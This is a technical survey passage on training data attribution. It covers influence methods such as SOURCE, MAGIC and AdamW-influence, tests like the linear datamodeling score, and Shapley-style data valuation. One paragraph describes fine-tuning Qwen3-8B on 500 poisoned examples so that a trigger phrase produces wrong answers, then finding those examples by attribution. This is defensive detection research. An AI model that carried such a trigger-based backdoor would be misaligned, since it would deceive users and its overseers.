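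The long product of factors then has a simple formula. A segment of K steps, with learning rate η and average Hessian H, multiplies any earlier change by about $e^{-\eta K H}$. Removing an example with average gradient g, from a dataset of N examples, changes the parameters by the end of that segment by about

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(I - e^{-\eta K H}\right)H^{-1}g.$$

In a direction with curvature σ, this multiplies the gradient by $(1-e^{-\eta K\sigma})/\sigma$, apart from the 1/N. When the curvature is high, this factor is close to 1/σ, as in an influence function. When the curvature is near zero, the factor is close to ηK, because training can move only so far in that direction in K steps. A damped influence function uses the factor 1/(σ + λ) instead, which behaves in much the same way if λ = 1/(ηK). SOURCE with a single segment is therefore close to an ordinary influence function, and its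 derivation gives a value for the damping λ, which researchers otherwise choose by hand. For example, a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 steps give λ = 0.1.

Bae and colleagues used six checkpoints and three segments, and approximated the curvature with EK-FAC. This takes about six times as much computation as an EK-FAC influence function, or three times as much in a version that averages the parameters within each segment. They tested the method on models with 560,000 to 120 million parameters, using the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which is the rank correlation, across random subsets of the training data, between a method's predicted outputs and the actual outputs of models retrained on those subsets.

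When each method used a single training run, SOURCE scored higher than TracIn, TRAK and influence functions on every task. Its advantage was clearest where the assumptions behind influence functions don't hold. In one test, training stopped after three passes through data that included corrupted labels or target values. Influence functions did worse than TracIn there, and SOURCE did best. In another, a network was trained on digits rotated by several angles, then on digits at one further angle, and the methods estimated how the first set affected the final model. SOURCE could score the first stage separately, while influence functions had to treat both stages as one dataset. But the correlations of all the methods dropped sharply when only one training example was removed.

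### Differentiating through the whole run

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, went back to exact unrolling and made it practical for much larger models. They give every training example a weight, normally 1, and treat the whole training run as a function f that turns a list of weights w into a measured output, such as the loss on a query. Their method, also called MAGIC, computes the gradient of f with respect to all the weights. The output for any other weighting is then approximately

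$$f(\mathbf{w}) \approx f(\mathbf{1}) + \nabla f(\mathbf{1})\cdot(\mathbf{w}-\mathbf{1}).$$

To predict the effect of removing a group of examples, one adds up their entries in the gradient and reverses the sign.

The algorithm works backwards from the finished model:

1. It finds how the output depends on the final state of the optimiser, the procedure that updates the parameters. The state consists of the parameters and anything else the optimiser carries from step to step.
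2. At each earlier step, it finds how the weights of that batch's examples affected the output through that step, and adds the result to their scores.
3. It then uses the chain rule to find how the output depends on the state before that step, and moves back one step further.

For plain SGD, this gives the same quantity as the formula of Hara and colleagues. But MAGIC differentiates whatever update rule the run used, and does not simplify the Hessian. It solves the storage problem with an algorithm called REPLAY, from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025). *GUILD* (2026) explains that REPLAY saves only a few checkpoints and reruns the steps between them whenever it needs a state it did not save. For a run of T steps, memory grows with log T, and computation takes on the order of T + T log T steps.

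An exact gradient is useful for prediction only if training is smooth, meaning that a small change in the examples' weights changes the gradient only a little. Doubling a small change to an example's weight should then roughly double the effect. If training is not smooth, the effect may change abruptly or reverse direction, and the gradient at one point is a poor guide to what happens when the weight falls to zero.

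Many standard training recipes are not smooth, so Ilyas and Engstrom adjusted them. With the Adam optimiser, for instance, they added a small constant inside a square root in the update rule to stop the gradients blowing up. Another workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but the scores then leave out the effect of the data used in those steps. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) found that whether MAGIC's scores were valid depended on the training recipe, and that over a full run the quantity carried backwards grew too large for the computer to represent.

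The predictions are very accurate when the recipe is suitable. Ilyas and Engstrom retrained ResNet-9, a small image classifier, after removing random 1% subsets of its training data, the 50,000 small photographs in CIFAR-10. The average rank correlation between predicted and true losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, it was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing. The Gemma test covered fine-tuning of a small set of added parameters on instruction data, but not the model's original training. Accuracy also fell as the experiments removed more data, up to 20%, because the straight-line approximation gets worse farther from the original weights.

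All the retrained models in these tests had the same seed as the original. This removes noise, but it also means the correlations describe how one particular run would have changed, rather than the average over many seeds. The earlier methods aim to predict that average, so the comparison is harder for them.

MAGIC needs a separate backward pass for each query, and each pass takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For a single query on CIFAR-10, the pass took about 15 minutes on one graphics processor, while earlier methods took 20 to 100 times as long. But the computation for those methods hardly increases with more queries, whereas 50 queries with MAGIC require the computation of 150 to 250 training runs. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) addresses this problem by treating the influences of all examples on all queries as one matrix to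 recover.

### Sources of error

Trajectory methods that need less computation use more approximations. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured the resulting errors. They studied an efficient form of SGD-influence from *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024). This method builds the Hessian from gradients and computes one reusable vector per training example, so new queries need no further backward pass.

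The error can be divided into three parts. Configuration error arises when the formula describes a different training procedure from the one that produced the model. Algorithmic error comes from approximations, mainly the assumption that effects are linear. System error, which comes from rounding and non-repeatable operations on graphics processors, was small.

The main configuration error is that the formulas assume plain SGD, while developers train nearly all modern language models with AdamW or a similar optimiser. AdamW keeps a running average of past gradients, so an example's gradient still contributes to updates after its own step. It also divides each parameter's update by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. Removing an example therefore changes both the size and the direction of later updates through these averages, and the factor $(I - \eta_t H_t)$ captures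 neither effect.

Deng and colleagues derived a corrected formula, AdamW-influence, which carries a change forward through the parameters and both running averages together. It takes about three times as much memory and computation. To test it, they removed an example from a single training step, reran the rest of training with everything else unchanged, and compared the true effects with the estimates. The table shows some of the Spearman correlations for models trained with AdamW.

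| Model | Learning rate | SGD-influence | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network, digits | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Small fully connected network, digits | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional network, digits | 0.0001 | 0.122 | 0.511 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca instructions | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
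| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

The new formula's advantage depends on whether it matches the optimiser. When Deng and colleagues trained the fully connected network with SGD at a learning rate of 0.001, SGD-influence had a correlation of 0.707 and AdamW-influence only 0.047.

Most of the remaining error came from the linear approximation. This error grows with the learning rate, because larger steps make the approximation worse, and with the number of training steps after an example is used, because the errors build up. For examples used just before the end of training, the estimated ranking within a batch was almost perfect at all three learning rates tested. Deng and colleagues therefore favour scores that estimate influence only a few steps ahead when choosing data during training.

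The GPT-2 experiments show the two effects together. Doubling the training set from 512 to 1,024 passages of 256 tokens doubled the run from 48 steps to 96. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the doubling lowered the correlation for AdamW-influence from 0.672 to 0.327. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the correlation fell only from 0.810 to 0.785.

These runs are very short, and the method was most accurate in the runs that changed the model least. The fully connected network reached a correlation of 0.948 at a learning rate of 0.000001. AdamW moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step, so a typical parameter moved by less than 0.0001 over the 78 steps of that run. High accuracy there is poor evidence that the method would work over the many thousands of steps in which a language model does most of its learning. Deng and colleagues did find a formula that predicts, without retraining,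 which scores are unreliable. In small networks, its rank correlation with the true size of the error was between 0.83 and 0.89.

### Influence that changes sign

An example can help with a query at one point in training and harm it at another. This happens even in the three-number model, where the training example 1 pulls the parameter up towards the query 5 while the parameter is below 1, but pulls it back down once it passes 1.

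Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, found the same pattern in networks that learn in stages. They trained a small network to list the features of animals and plants. It learned to separate animals from plants first, then mammals from birds. During the first stage, the example "dog" helped the network learn about "sparrow", since both are animals. In the next stage it hindered learning about "sparrow", because the network now had to tell the two apart. They saw the same reversal when they retrained the network without "dog" and compared the losses throughout training. They also removed examples for short periods only, and the loss changed most when an example was removed at the peak of its estimated influence.

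Researchers have traced influence through the training of Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. They estimated the influence between two pieces of text by measuring how the losses on them rose and fell together across many slightly altered copies of a checkpoint. Very early in training, learning about opening delimiters, such as left brackets, helped the models learn about closing ones, and vice versa, but this soon reversed as the models learned to distinguish them. Text that repeats an earlier pattern began to gain influence on similar text after about 128 steps, and this influence peaked at around 30,000 steps and then declined. In a separate experiment, giving such text extra weight sped up a model's learning to continue repeated patterns more when the weight was added just as that learning began than when it was added earlier.

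Lee and colleagues point out that when a method adds up an example's influence over a whole run, opposite effects from different stages may cancel. An example with a total near zero may have done nothing, or it may have helped at one stage and done equal harm at another. The total can still correctly estimate the example's effect on the finished model, but it can't distinguish these two cases.

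## How can an influence score be checked?

The most direct way to check an influence score is to change the training data, retrain the model and compare the result with the estimate. But retraining takes a lot of computation, and its results vary from run to run. Researchers therefore use several tests, some of which need no retraining. A method can do well on one test and badly on another.

The simplest test is to look at the highest-scoring examples and judge whether they seem relevant. Park and colleagues consider this a useful sanity check but a subjective one. Two photographs can look alike even if neither has much influence on how the model classifies the other.

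### Removing examples and retraining

In the leave-one-out test, researchers retrain the model without one training example, repeat this for other examples, and correlate the true effects with the estimates. For the *dattri* benchmark, Deng and colleagues did this for each of 5,000 digit images. Every method they could run beat chance on a linear classifier, but none did on a small neural network.

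Low correlations between influence scores and leave-one-out estimates may be partly due to noise in the estimates, which lowers the correlation even for an accurate method. Removing one image from 5,000 usually has a tiny effect, which variation between training runs can hide. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) found that leave-one-out estimates were as unstable as the scores that researchers judge against them.

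Removing many examples at once has a larger effect than removing one, so the effect is easier to tell from noise. Researchers usually remove the top-ranked examples, retrain, and check whether the behaviour changes more than it does after removing the same number at random. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, describe a variant called the brittleness test, which counts how many top-ranked examples must be removed before the model's answer to a query changes.

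Li and colleagues ran a removal test on Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model. They fine-tuned it on 5,000 science questions, 500 of which taught it to give a wrong answer when a trigger phrase appeared in a certain context. The model then gave the wrong answer to 80.9% of such prompts. After they removed the 10% of examples that TracIn ranked highest and retrained, the figure fell to 5.3%. Removing exactly the 500 harmful examples instead lowered it to 5.0%.

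This is good evidence that the removed examples together caused the behaviour, but it does not show how much each one contributed or whether the other 90% of the ranking is accurate.

### Finding mislabelled examples

Another common test is to give wrong labels to some of the training data, rank the examples by self-influence (each one's influence on its own loss) and count how many mislabelled examples appear near the top. Pruthi and colleagues used this test for TracIn. They expect mislabelled examples to rank high because, as outliers, they have a strong influence, and because training on one lowers the loss on its own wrong label, which makes it a proponent of itself.

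Success at this test does not show that a score predicts the results of retraining, because self-influence leaves out the effect of one example on another, which is the hard part to estimate. When an example serves as its own query, TracIn's product of two gradients is the squared length of that example's gradient. *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* (2024) points out that both TracIn and influence functions effectively measure only the size of each example's gradient in this test.

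In the three-number model at θ = 3, the squared gradients for the 1, the 2 and the 6 are 16, 4 and 36. Their losses are 4, 1 and 9, which give the same ranking. The 6 stands out as the outlier in both lists, but neither list shows that it helps with the query 5 and harms the query 2.

The results in *dattri* confirm that a method can predict the outputs of retrained models without being able to find wrong labels, and vice versa. Grad-Cos, a simple method, divides the product of two gradients by their lengths, so every example has a self-influence of exactly 1 and the method cannot find wrong labels. Yet it did better than chance at predicting the outputs of neural networks retrained on random subsets. Two other methods, also tested on neural networks, did better than chance at finding wrong labels but not at predicting retrained outputs.

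The ranking of the leading methods can also change with the test used. In *f-INE*, TracIn beat TRAK by about 14% at finding mislabelled digits. When Park and colleagues tested predictions of retraining on CIFAR-10, TRAK scored 0.271 and TracIn 0.056.

A method can also fail a detection test even if it perfectly predicts the results of retraining. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) describes a test with 20 poisoned images, which an attacker might plant to cause a particular error. Influence functions ranked only 2 of them among the top 190 images. The researchers then measured true leave-one-out effects, which for many poisoned images were almost as small as for ordinary images. This is probably because removing one poisoned image left 19 others to cause the same error.

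A more demanding version of the test ranks examples by how much they harm performance on correctly labelled validation data. *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* (2022) and Li and colleagues both use this version. It involves the effect of one example on another, but the result depends heavily on how the researcher measures performance. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, 20% of the labels were wrong. When TracIn measured influence on the validation loss, 54% of the examples in its top-ranked tenth were mislabelled. When it measured influence on the model's raw score for the correct category, 83% were. The same change lowered the figure for influence functions from 65% to 49%.

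Retraining without TracIn's top-ranked tenth raised test accuracy by 1.06 percentage points with the loss-based ranking and by 3.20 points with the other ranking.

### The linear datamodeling score

Park and colleagues introduced the LDS to test predictions of retraining across the whole training set, not just for the top-ranked examples. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a query and a measured output, and compute an influence score for every training example.
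2. Draw random subsets of the training data, each usually containing half of it.
3. Train a model on each subset, preferably several times with different seeds, and average its outputs on the query.
4. Predict the output for each subset by adding up the scores of the examples in it.
5. Compute the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual outputs across the subsets.
6. Repeat this for many queries and average the correlations. The same retrained models serve for all of them.

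The three-number model's training set has only three subsets of size two. The influence function's estimated effects of adding the 1, the 2 and the 6 are −0.67, −0.33 and +1, respectively, on the model's prediction. The estimated effects on its average loss on the validation numbers 2 and 5 are +0.67, +0.33 and −1.

| Subset | Sum of scores for the prediction | Actual prediction | Sum of scores for the loss | Actual loss |
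|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | −1 | 1.5 | +1 | 6.25 |
| 1 and 6 | +0.33 | 3.5 | −0.33 | 2.25 |
| 2 and 6 | +0.67 | 4 | −0.67 | 2.5 |

The sums rank the subsets correctly for the prediction, so the LDS is 1, even though the estimates are a third too small. For the loss, they put the last two subsets in the wrong order, so the LDS is 0.5.

The loss is harder to predict because it does not change in proportion to the data added. Park and colleagues point out that if a sum of scores cannot describe an output well, no attribution method can get a high LDS for that output. For classifiers, they therefore use the log-odds of the correct answer instead of the loss.

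The LDS has other limits besides ignoring scale. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) explains that it tests only sums of individual scores, so also modeling how examples interact cannot improve a method's LDS. The LDS also measures how well scores describe a training procedure, rather than one trained model. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this with GPT-2 and a set of Wikipedia articles. TRAK scores had an LDS of 0.161 when computed from a model fine-tuned on the articles, and a slightly higher LDS of 0.182 when computed from the original model before fine-tuning. A high LDS is therefore weak evidence about why a specific model behaves as it does.

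### How noise affects the LDS

Published LDS values are often low. TRAK's 0.271 was the best CIFAR-10 result in its comparison, and part of the gap between that and a perfect 1 comes from the test itself. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) used 12,000 trained image classifiers and 8,000 fine-tuned copies each of the language models BERT and GPT-2 to analyse three sources of error: training noise, noise in the attribution method, and the use of too few subsets.

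Training noise makes the reference values inaccurate. Let F be the output for a subset averaged over all possible seeds. A single training run gives F + ε, where ε is noise with an average of zero. Averaging R runs divides the variance of the noise by R, so the variance of the measured outputs across subsets is

$$\sigma_F^2 + \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{R}.$$

Let g be the output predicted from the scores. The correlation between g and the measured outputs is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. The noise is independent of g, so it leaves the covariance unchanged, but it increases the standard deviation of the measured outputs. Therefore

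$$\text{measured correlation} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(g,F)}{\sigma_g\sqrt{\sigma_F^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2/R}} = \frac{\text{true correlation}}{\sqrt{1+L/R}}, \qquad L = \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\sigma_F^2}.$$

L is the noise-to-signal ratio, the variance caused by the seed divided by the variance caused by the choice of data. The table gives the median L over queries in each of the three settings, and the share of the true correlation that a test would show.

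| Model and task | L | Shown with one seed | Shown with five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, classifying CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.43 | 48% | 77% |
| BERT, judging whether a sentence answers a question | 0.19 | 92% | 98% |
| GPT-2, predicting Wikipedia text | 0.39 | 85% | 96% |

On CIFAR-10, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.29 if each subset were trained with only one seed. Training noise lowers the measured correlation no matter how many subsets are used. Park and colleagues used five seeds per subset, so with the same noise ratio, TRAK's measured correlation of 0.271 would correspond to a true value of about 0.35.

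The language settings are much less noisy, probably because both models started from fixed pretrained parameters, which left less for the seed to change. The image classifiers started from random parameters. The low ratios for BERT and GPT-2 are therefore a poor guide to language models trained from scratch.

The remedy is to train at least two models on each subset. The differences between models trained on the same subset give an estimate of the noise variance, which Vary and colleagues subtract from the variance of the measured outputs. On CIFAR-10, this correction with two seeds per subset removed much of the bias that remained after simply averaging over 20 seeds. The formula applies to Pearson correlation, but the LDS uses Spearman, so they convert between the two by assuming that predicted and actual outputs are jointly normal. The conversion was accurate to within 0.006 on average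 across 220 settings.

Researchers may also want the ordinary five-seed LDS, including its noise, so that they can compare their results with published ones. Vary and colleagues estimated it from two seeds per subset, which took between a fifth and a half as many retrainings for the same accuracy.

Noise in the attribution method comes from random choices in computing the scores, such as which trained model supplies the gradients. It lowers the correlation in the same way as training noise, with the number of averaged sets of scores replacing R in the formula. But unlike training noise, it is a real defect in the scores, and it affects anyone who uses a single set. The formula is still useful because it predicts how much a larger ensemble would help. Forecasts from two sets of scores were usually within 0.008 of the measured LDS of larger ensembles, though single-model TRAK on CIFAR-10 needed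 five sets.

The last error comes from using too few subsets. Besides making the result less precise, a small number of subsets pulls the Spearman correlation towards zero. With M subsets, the average error is

$$\frac{3(\tau-\rho)}{M+1},$$

where ρ is the true Spearman correlation and τ is Kendall's tau, which is usually closer to zero. If ρ is 0.40 and τ is 0.27, a test with ten subsets will give about 0.36 on average. Averaging over more queries does not remove this bias, but Vary and colleagues correct it with a simple formula that combines the two correlations. On CIFAR-10, 32 subsets with the correction were as accurate as 96 without it. Even four subsets gave a typical error of only 3.2% compared with the full 300. That figure is an average over 2,000 queries, and the result for any one query would be much less certain.

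### Why exact scores can disagree

A low correlation may also mean that the score and the test measure different kinds of influence. Li and colleagues distinguish this mismatch from approximation error, which is an inaccurate calculation of the intended quantity. The score and the test can differ in the behaviour they measure, the change to the example, or the way the model responds to that change.

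Their clothing classifier makes it possible to separate the two because they could compute accurate reference answers for it. They trained it on 20,000 FashionMNIST pictures and ranked 1,000 of those by influence on each of 1,000 queries. In each comparison they varied one choice and used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the two rankings agreed.

| Choice varied | Rankings compared | Kendall's tau |
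|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Loss and margin over the next-best category | 0.747 |
| Behaviour | Loss and raw score for the category | 0.408 |
| Change to the example | Removal and very slight extra weight | 0.980 |
| Change to the example | Removal and much larger extra weight | 0.771 |
| Response of the model | One training step and five steps | 0.957 |
| Response of the model | One training step and full re-optimisation | 0.043 |

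The last comparison is between the effect of one extra training step on an example and an influence function, which assumes full re-optimisation. The two rankings had a tau of 0.043, which means they put only about 52% of pairs of examples in the same order, when chance would give 50%. They agreed more about the most influential examples: the top 5% of each ranking shared 38% of their examples. A small neural network trained on CIFAR-10 gave a similar tau, 0.058.

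Influence after one training step and influence after re-optimisation can rank examples in opposite orders, even when both are calculated exactly, because only the second depends on the curvature of the loss. Suppose a model has two parameters, and its loss has a curvature of 10 along the first and 0.1 along the second. Example A has a gradient of 1 along the first parameter only, and example B has a gradient of 0.5 along the second only. A query has a gradient of 1 along both. After one training step, A has twice as much influence on the query as B, because only the gradients matter. Re-optimisation divides by the curvature, so A's influence becomes 1/10 = 0.1 and B's becomes 0.5/0.1 = 5.

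Li and colleagues measured approximation error by keeping all three choices fixed and comparing each straight-line estimate with the true result of the same change. The estimates closely matched the true results for small changes but became less accurate as the training step or the extra weight grew. The raw score for a category after a single step was an exception. It depends linearly on this classifier's parameters, so a straight-line estimate of it stays accurate however large the step.

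A fair test of accuracy therefore needs a reference that matches the score in all three respects. Otherwise, an accurate score can look useless. For example, Bae and colleagues found that influence estimates matched the PBRF but not retraining. But someone who wants to know what retraining would do still needs to test the score against retraining, even if the score was designed for another purpose.

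### Checks for very large models

An LDS test takes hundreds of training runs, which is not feasible for the largest models. *Bergson* (2026), which presents a software library for data attribution, offers a substitute that uses artificial facts. It tests whether a method can find the training texts that logically imply a given statement. However, a text can imply a fact without being the reason a model learned it.

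*LoRIF* uses the tail-patch score, which measures how much more probable the correct answer becomes after another training step on the top-ranked examples. Among the methods it compares, those with a higher LDS also had a higher tail-patch score, except for one that ranks examples by the similarity of the model's internal representations. *LoRIF* concludes that the tail-patch score is a faithful substitute when retraining is impossible.

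That conclusion may be too strong. The tail-patch score measures the effect of one training step, and the FashionMNIST experiment shows that this can differ greatly from the effect of re-optimising the model. The score also covers only the top-ranked examples. It is more useful for choosing between similar methods than for showing that any of them predicts the effects of retraining.

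## How does game theory put a value on training data?

Leave-one-out effects can give two identical examples a value of zero each, even if the model would be useless without the pair.

Cooperative game theory studies how to share what a group produces together. Applied to training data, it treats the examples as players. Any subset of them can form a team, and the team's payoff is the utility of that subset. An example's value is an average of its marginal contributions to teams of different sizes.

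### A game with three clients

The players can also be whole datasets. Suppose three clients, such as hospitals, supply data for one model. Clients 1 and 2 hold the same data, worth 2/3 whether one or both take part. Client 3 holds different data, which add 1/3 to any group, so all three together are worth 1.

Removing client 1 or client 2 alone does not change the model's worth, and removing client 3 alone lowers it by 1/3. These leave-one-out effects add up to only 1/3, which leaves two-thirds of the model's worth unassigned.

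Lloyd Shapley proposed a different rule in the early 1950s. If the clients join one at a time, each gets credit for the rise in utility when it joins. A client's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible joining orders.

| Order of joining | Client 1 | Client 2 | Client 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
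| 3, 1, 2 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Average | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Clients 1 and 2 each arrive before the other in half the orders, so they split the 2/3 equally.

The Banzhaf value averages over subsets instead of orders. Client 1 adds 2/3 when it joins nobody, 0 when it joins client 2, 2/3 when it joins client 3, and 0 when it joins both, for an average of 1/3. Client 2 gets the same by symmetry, and client 3 adds 1/3 every time, so the Banzhaf values equal the Shapley values here.

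Clients with equal values can differ in how hard they are to replace. Removing client 1 does not harm the model, but removing client 3 does.

### The axioms and the one in dispute

For a set N of n examples and a utility function U, the Shapley value of example i is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\bigl[U(S\cup\{i\})-U(S)\bigr].$$

The binomial coefficient counts the subsets of the same size as S, so the formula averages the marginal contributions within each size, then averages those averages over the n possible sizes, from 0 to n − 1. This matches the average over orders because example i is equally likely to arrive in any position in a random order.

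The case for this formula rests on a theorem that Shapley published in 1953. As Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues (2022) explain in *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning*, it is the only rule that satisfies four axioms in every game:

- Null player: an example that adds nothing to any subset has a value of zero.
- Symmetry: two examples that add the same amount to every subset have the same value.
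- Linearity: if the utility is the sum of two scores, an example's value is the sum of its values for the two scores.
- Efficiency: the values add up to the utility of the full dataset, measured from the utility of having no data.

Linearity is useful in practice because it allows a separate calculation for each validation case, followed by an average.

Efficiency is the axiom that machine-learning researchers dispute. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), who were building a market for medical records, wanted it in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* because it distributes the full worth of the data among the contributors. Kwon and Zou (2021) argue in *Beta Shapley* that it is not essential in machine learning. Finding bad data requires only a ranking, which stays the same if every value is doubled, even though the total changes. Wang and Jia (2022) add in *Data Banzhaf*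 that a utility such as accuracy often has no direct relation to money, so there is little reason to make the values add up to the total utility. Someone dividing a fixed sum could also rescale values that don't satisfy efficiency so that they add up to that sum, although the rescaled shares would generally violate linearity.

Efficiency also has a statistical drawback. It forces every subset size to count equally, even though noise easily hides the effect of a single example in large subsets. Kwon and Zou demonstrated this with sets of 200 examples, a tenth of which had wrong labels. The mislabelled examples clearly contributed less than the others in small subsets, but in subsets of more than about 150 examples, the two groups were indistinguishable on all four datasets shown.

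### Semivalues

Without efficiency, the first three axioms allow many rules, including leave-one-out effects. Ghorbani and Zou (2019) overlooked this in *What is your data worth?*, which introduced the name Data Shapley. They listed only those three axioms and stated that they determine the Shapley value up to a constant multiple.

The rules that satisfy the first three axioms are the semivalues. Each is a weighted average of marginal contributions,

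$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}p(|S|)\bigl[U(S\cup\{i\})-U(S)\bigr],$$

where the weight p depends only on the size of S, and the weights of all the subsets add up to 1.

We can compare the main semivalues by imagining that we build S at random, including each of the other examples with probability t. The choice of t determines which sizes of S get the most weight.

| Semivalue | Inclusion probability t | Subsets that count most |
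|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Always 1 | Only the full set of other examples |
| Shapley | Any value from 0 to 1, equally likely | Every size equally |
| Beta(4,1) Shapley | Random, 1/5 on average | Small subsets |
| Banzhaf | Always 1/2 | About half of the other examples |

Beta Shapley is a family of semivalues with two parameters, α and β. It draws t from a distribution with density proportional to $t^{\beta-1}(1-t)^{\alpha-1}$. Setting both parameters to 1 gives the ordinary Shapley value. Raising α moves the weight towards small subsets, and raising β moves it towards the full dataset, so Beta(1,β) approaches leave-one-out as β grows.

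The Banzhaf value gives every subset the same weight, $1/2^{n-1}$. Most subsets contain about half the data, so mid-sized subsets get most of the total weight. With 1,001 examples, about 95% of the Banzhaf weight falls on subsets containing 469 to 531 of the other 1,000, while the Shapley value gives those sizes about 6% of its weight. Wang and Jia proposed using the Banzhaf value for data because its rankings withstand more noise in the utility than those of any other semivalue.

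The three-number model from the earlier sections shows how much the weights matter. The utility here is the fall in average validation loss from 14.5, the loss of an untrained model that predicts 0. The first three columns of figures give each example's average marginal contribution to subsets of each size.

| Example | To no others | To one other | To both others (leave-one-out) | Banzhaf | Shapley | Beta(4,1) |
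|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2.25 | 0 | 2.625 | 2.75 | 4.60 |
| 2 | 10 | 4.125 | −0.25 | 4.5 | 4.625 | 7.75 |
| 6 | 6 | 4.125 | 3.75 | 4.5 | 4.625 | 5.35 |

Leave-one-out ranks the 2 last, because it is slightly harmful once the other two are present. Beta(4,1) ranks it first, because it is the best example to have alone. The Shapley and Banzhaf values rank it equal to the 6. Only the Shapley values add up to 12, the total fall in loss, whereas the Banzhaf values add up to 11.625. The starting prediction of 0 is arbitrary, but a different one would change all the values within a column by the same amount, so the rankings would stay the same.

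Kwon and Zou compared semivalues on 15 classification datasets, flipping 10% of the labels in each and using logistic regression as the model. They flagged the examples with the lowest values and computed an F1 score, which is 1 if the flagged examples are exactly the mislabelled ones. Beta(16,1) had the highest average, 0.458, followed by Beta(4,1) with 0.451. The ordinary Shapley value scored 0.411 and leave-one-out 0.178. Giving all the weight to tiny subsets, by measuring each example's contribution to a single other example, scored 0.442. When Kwon and Zou instead removed low-value examples one by one from the full dataset, the ordinary Shapley value did slightly better than the rest, even though it gives small subsets less weight than the two Beta versions do.

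### Sampling random orders

An exact calculation needs the utility of every subset, and each subset requires training a separate model. Twenty examples have about a million subsets, and 100 have more than 10³⁰. *Local Shapley* (2026) notes that computing even one player's value in a general game is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a large logic puzzle.

The standard way round this is to sample random orders instead of trying them all. Ghorbani and Zou added a shortcut and named the result truncated Monte Carlo Shapley:

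1. Measure the utility of the full dataset, and set a tolerance based on how much the score varies when the test set is resampled.
2. Put the training examples in a random order.
3. Add them one at a time, training a model after each addition. Credit the change in utility to the example just added.
4. When the utility comes within the tolerance of the full dataset's, stop training and give the remaining examples in that order a credit of zero.
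5. Repeat with new orders, averaging each example's credits, until the averages settle.

Truncation skips the training runs that take the most computation, those on large subsets, where marginal contributions are usually smallest. On artificial datasets of 4 to 14 examples, small enough to calculate the true values exactly, the estimates had a Pearson correlation of 0.984 to 0.995 with those values. In larger tests, Ghorbani and Zou computed credits for only the first quarter of each order. The resulting ranking still had a correlation of around 0.8 with the ranking from complete orders.

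Guaranteeing accurate estimates takes far more computation. With model accuracy as the utility, a standard bound requires about 212,000 orders, or 212 million training runs without truncation, to give a 95% chance that all of 1,000 values are within 0.01 of the truth. Even that margin would be too wide to be of much use, because the values add up to at most 1 and so average no more than 0.001. Actual errors are usually smaller than this worst-case bound, but without a practical guarantee, researchers generally have to stop sampling when the estimates look stable.

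Other sampling schemes need fewer trained models for the same accuracy. Jia and colleagues adapted group testing, a technique for finding defective items by testing them in batches. They train models on random subsets and use every result to estimate the differences in value between pairs of examples. The efficiency property fixes the sum of all the values, so these differences determine each value. For a given overall error, the number of training runs grows roughly as n(log n)² instead of n² log n, where n is the number of examples. Rozemberczki and colleagues describe a simpler refinement, which uses each random order together with its reverse to reduce sampling error.

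To reduce computation, Ghorbani and Zou also tried replacing full training with a single gradient step per example. The resulting values had a correlation of 0.86 with truncated Monte Carlo values for breast cancer data, but only 0.57 for a set of flower photographs.

*Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) still used truncated sampling for small models (logistic and ridge regression), but used a different estimator for language models.

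### The first Data Shapley experiments

Experiments by Ghorbani and Zou did much to establish the idea that Shapley values could reveal data quality. The experiments used small datasets or simple models, often a classifier trained on top of a fixed, pretrained network.

They first looked for deliberate labelling errors in three datasets:

| Data | Model | Training examples | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
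| Spam messages | Naive Bayes | 3,000 | 600 |
| Flower photographs | Logistic regression | 1,000 | 100 |
| Pictures of shirts and T-shirts | Small convolutional network | 1,000 | 100 |

In all three, checking examples in order of Shapley value, lowest first, found the errors faster than using leave-one-out effects. Leave-one-out did reasonably well with logistic regression, but about as badly as a random search with the other two models. In another test, the researchers added visual noise to 100 of 1,000 photographs of dogs and fish. The more noise they added, the lower the average value of the altered photographs was relative to the clean ones.

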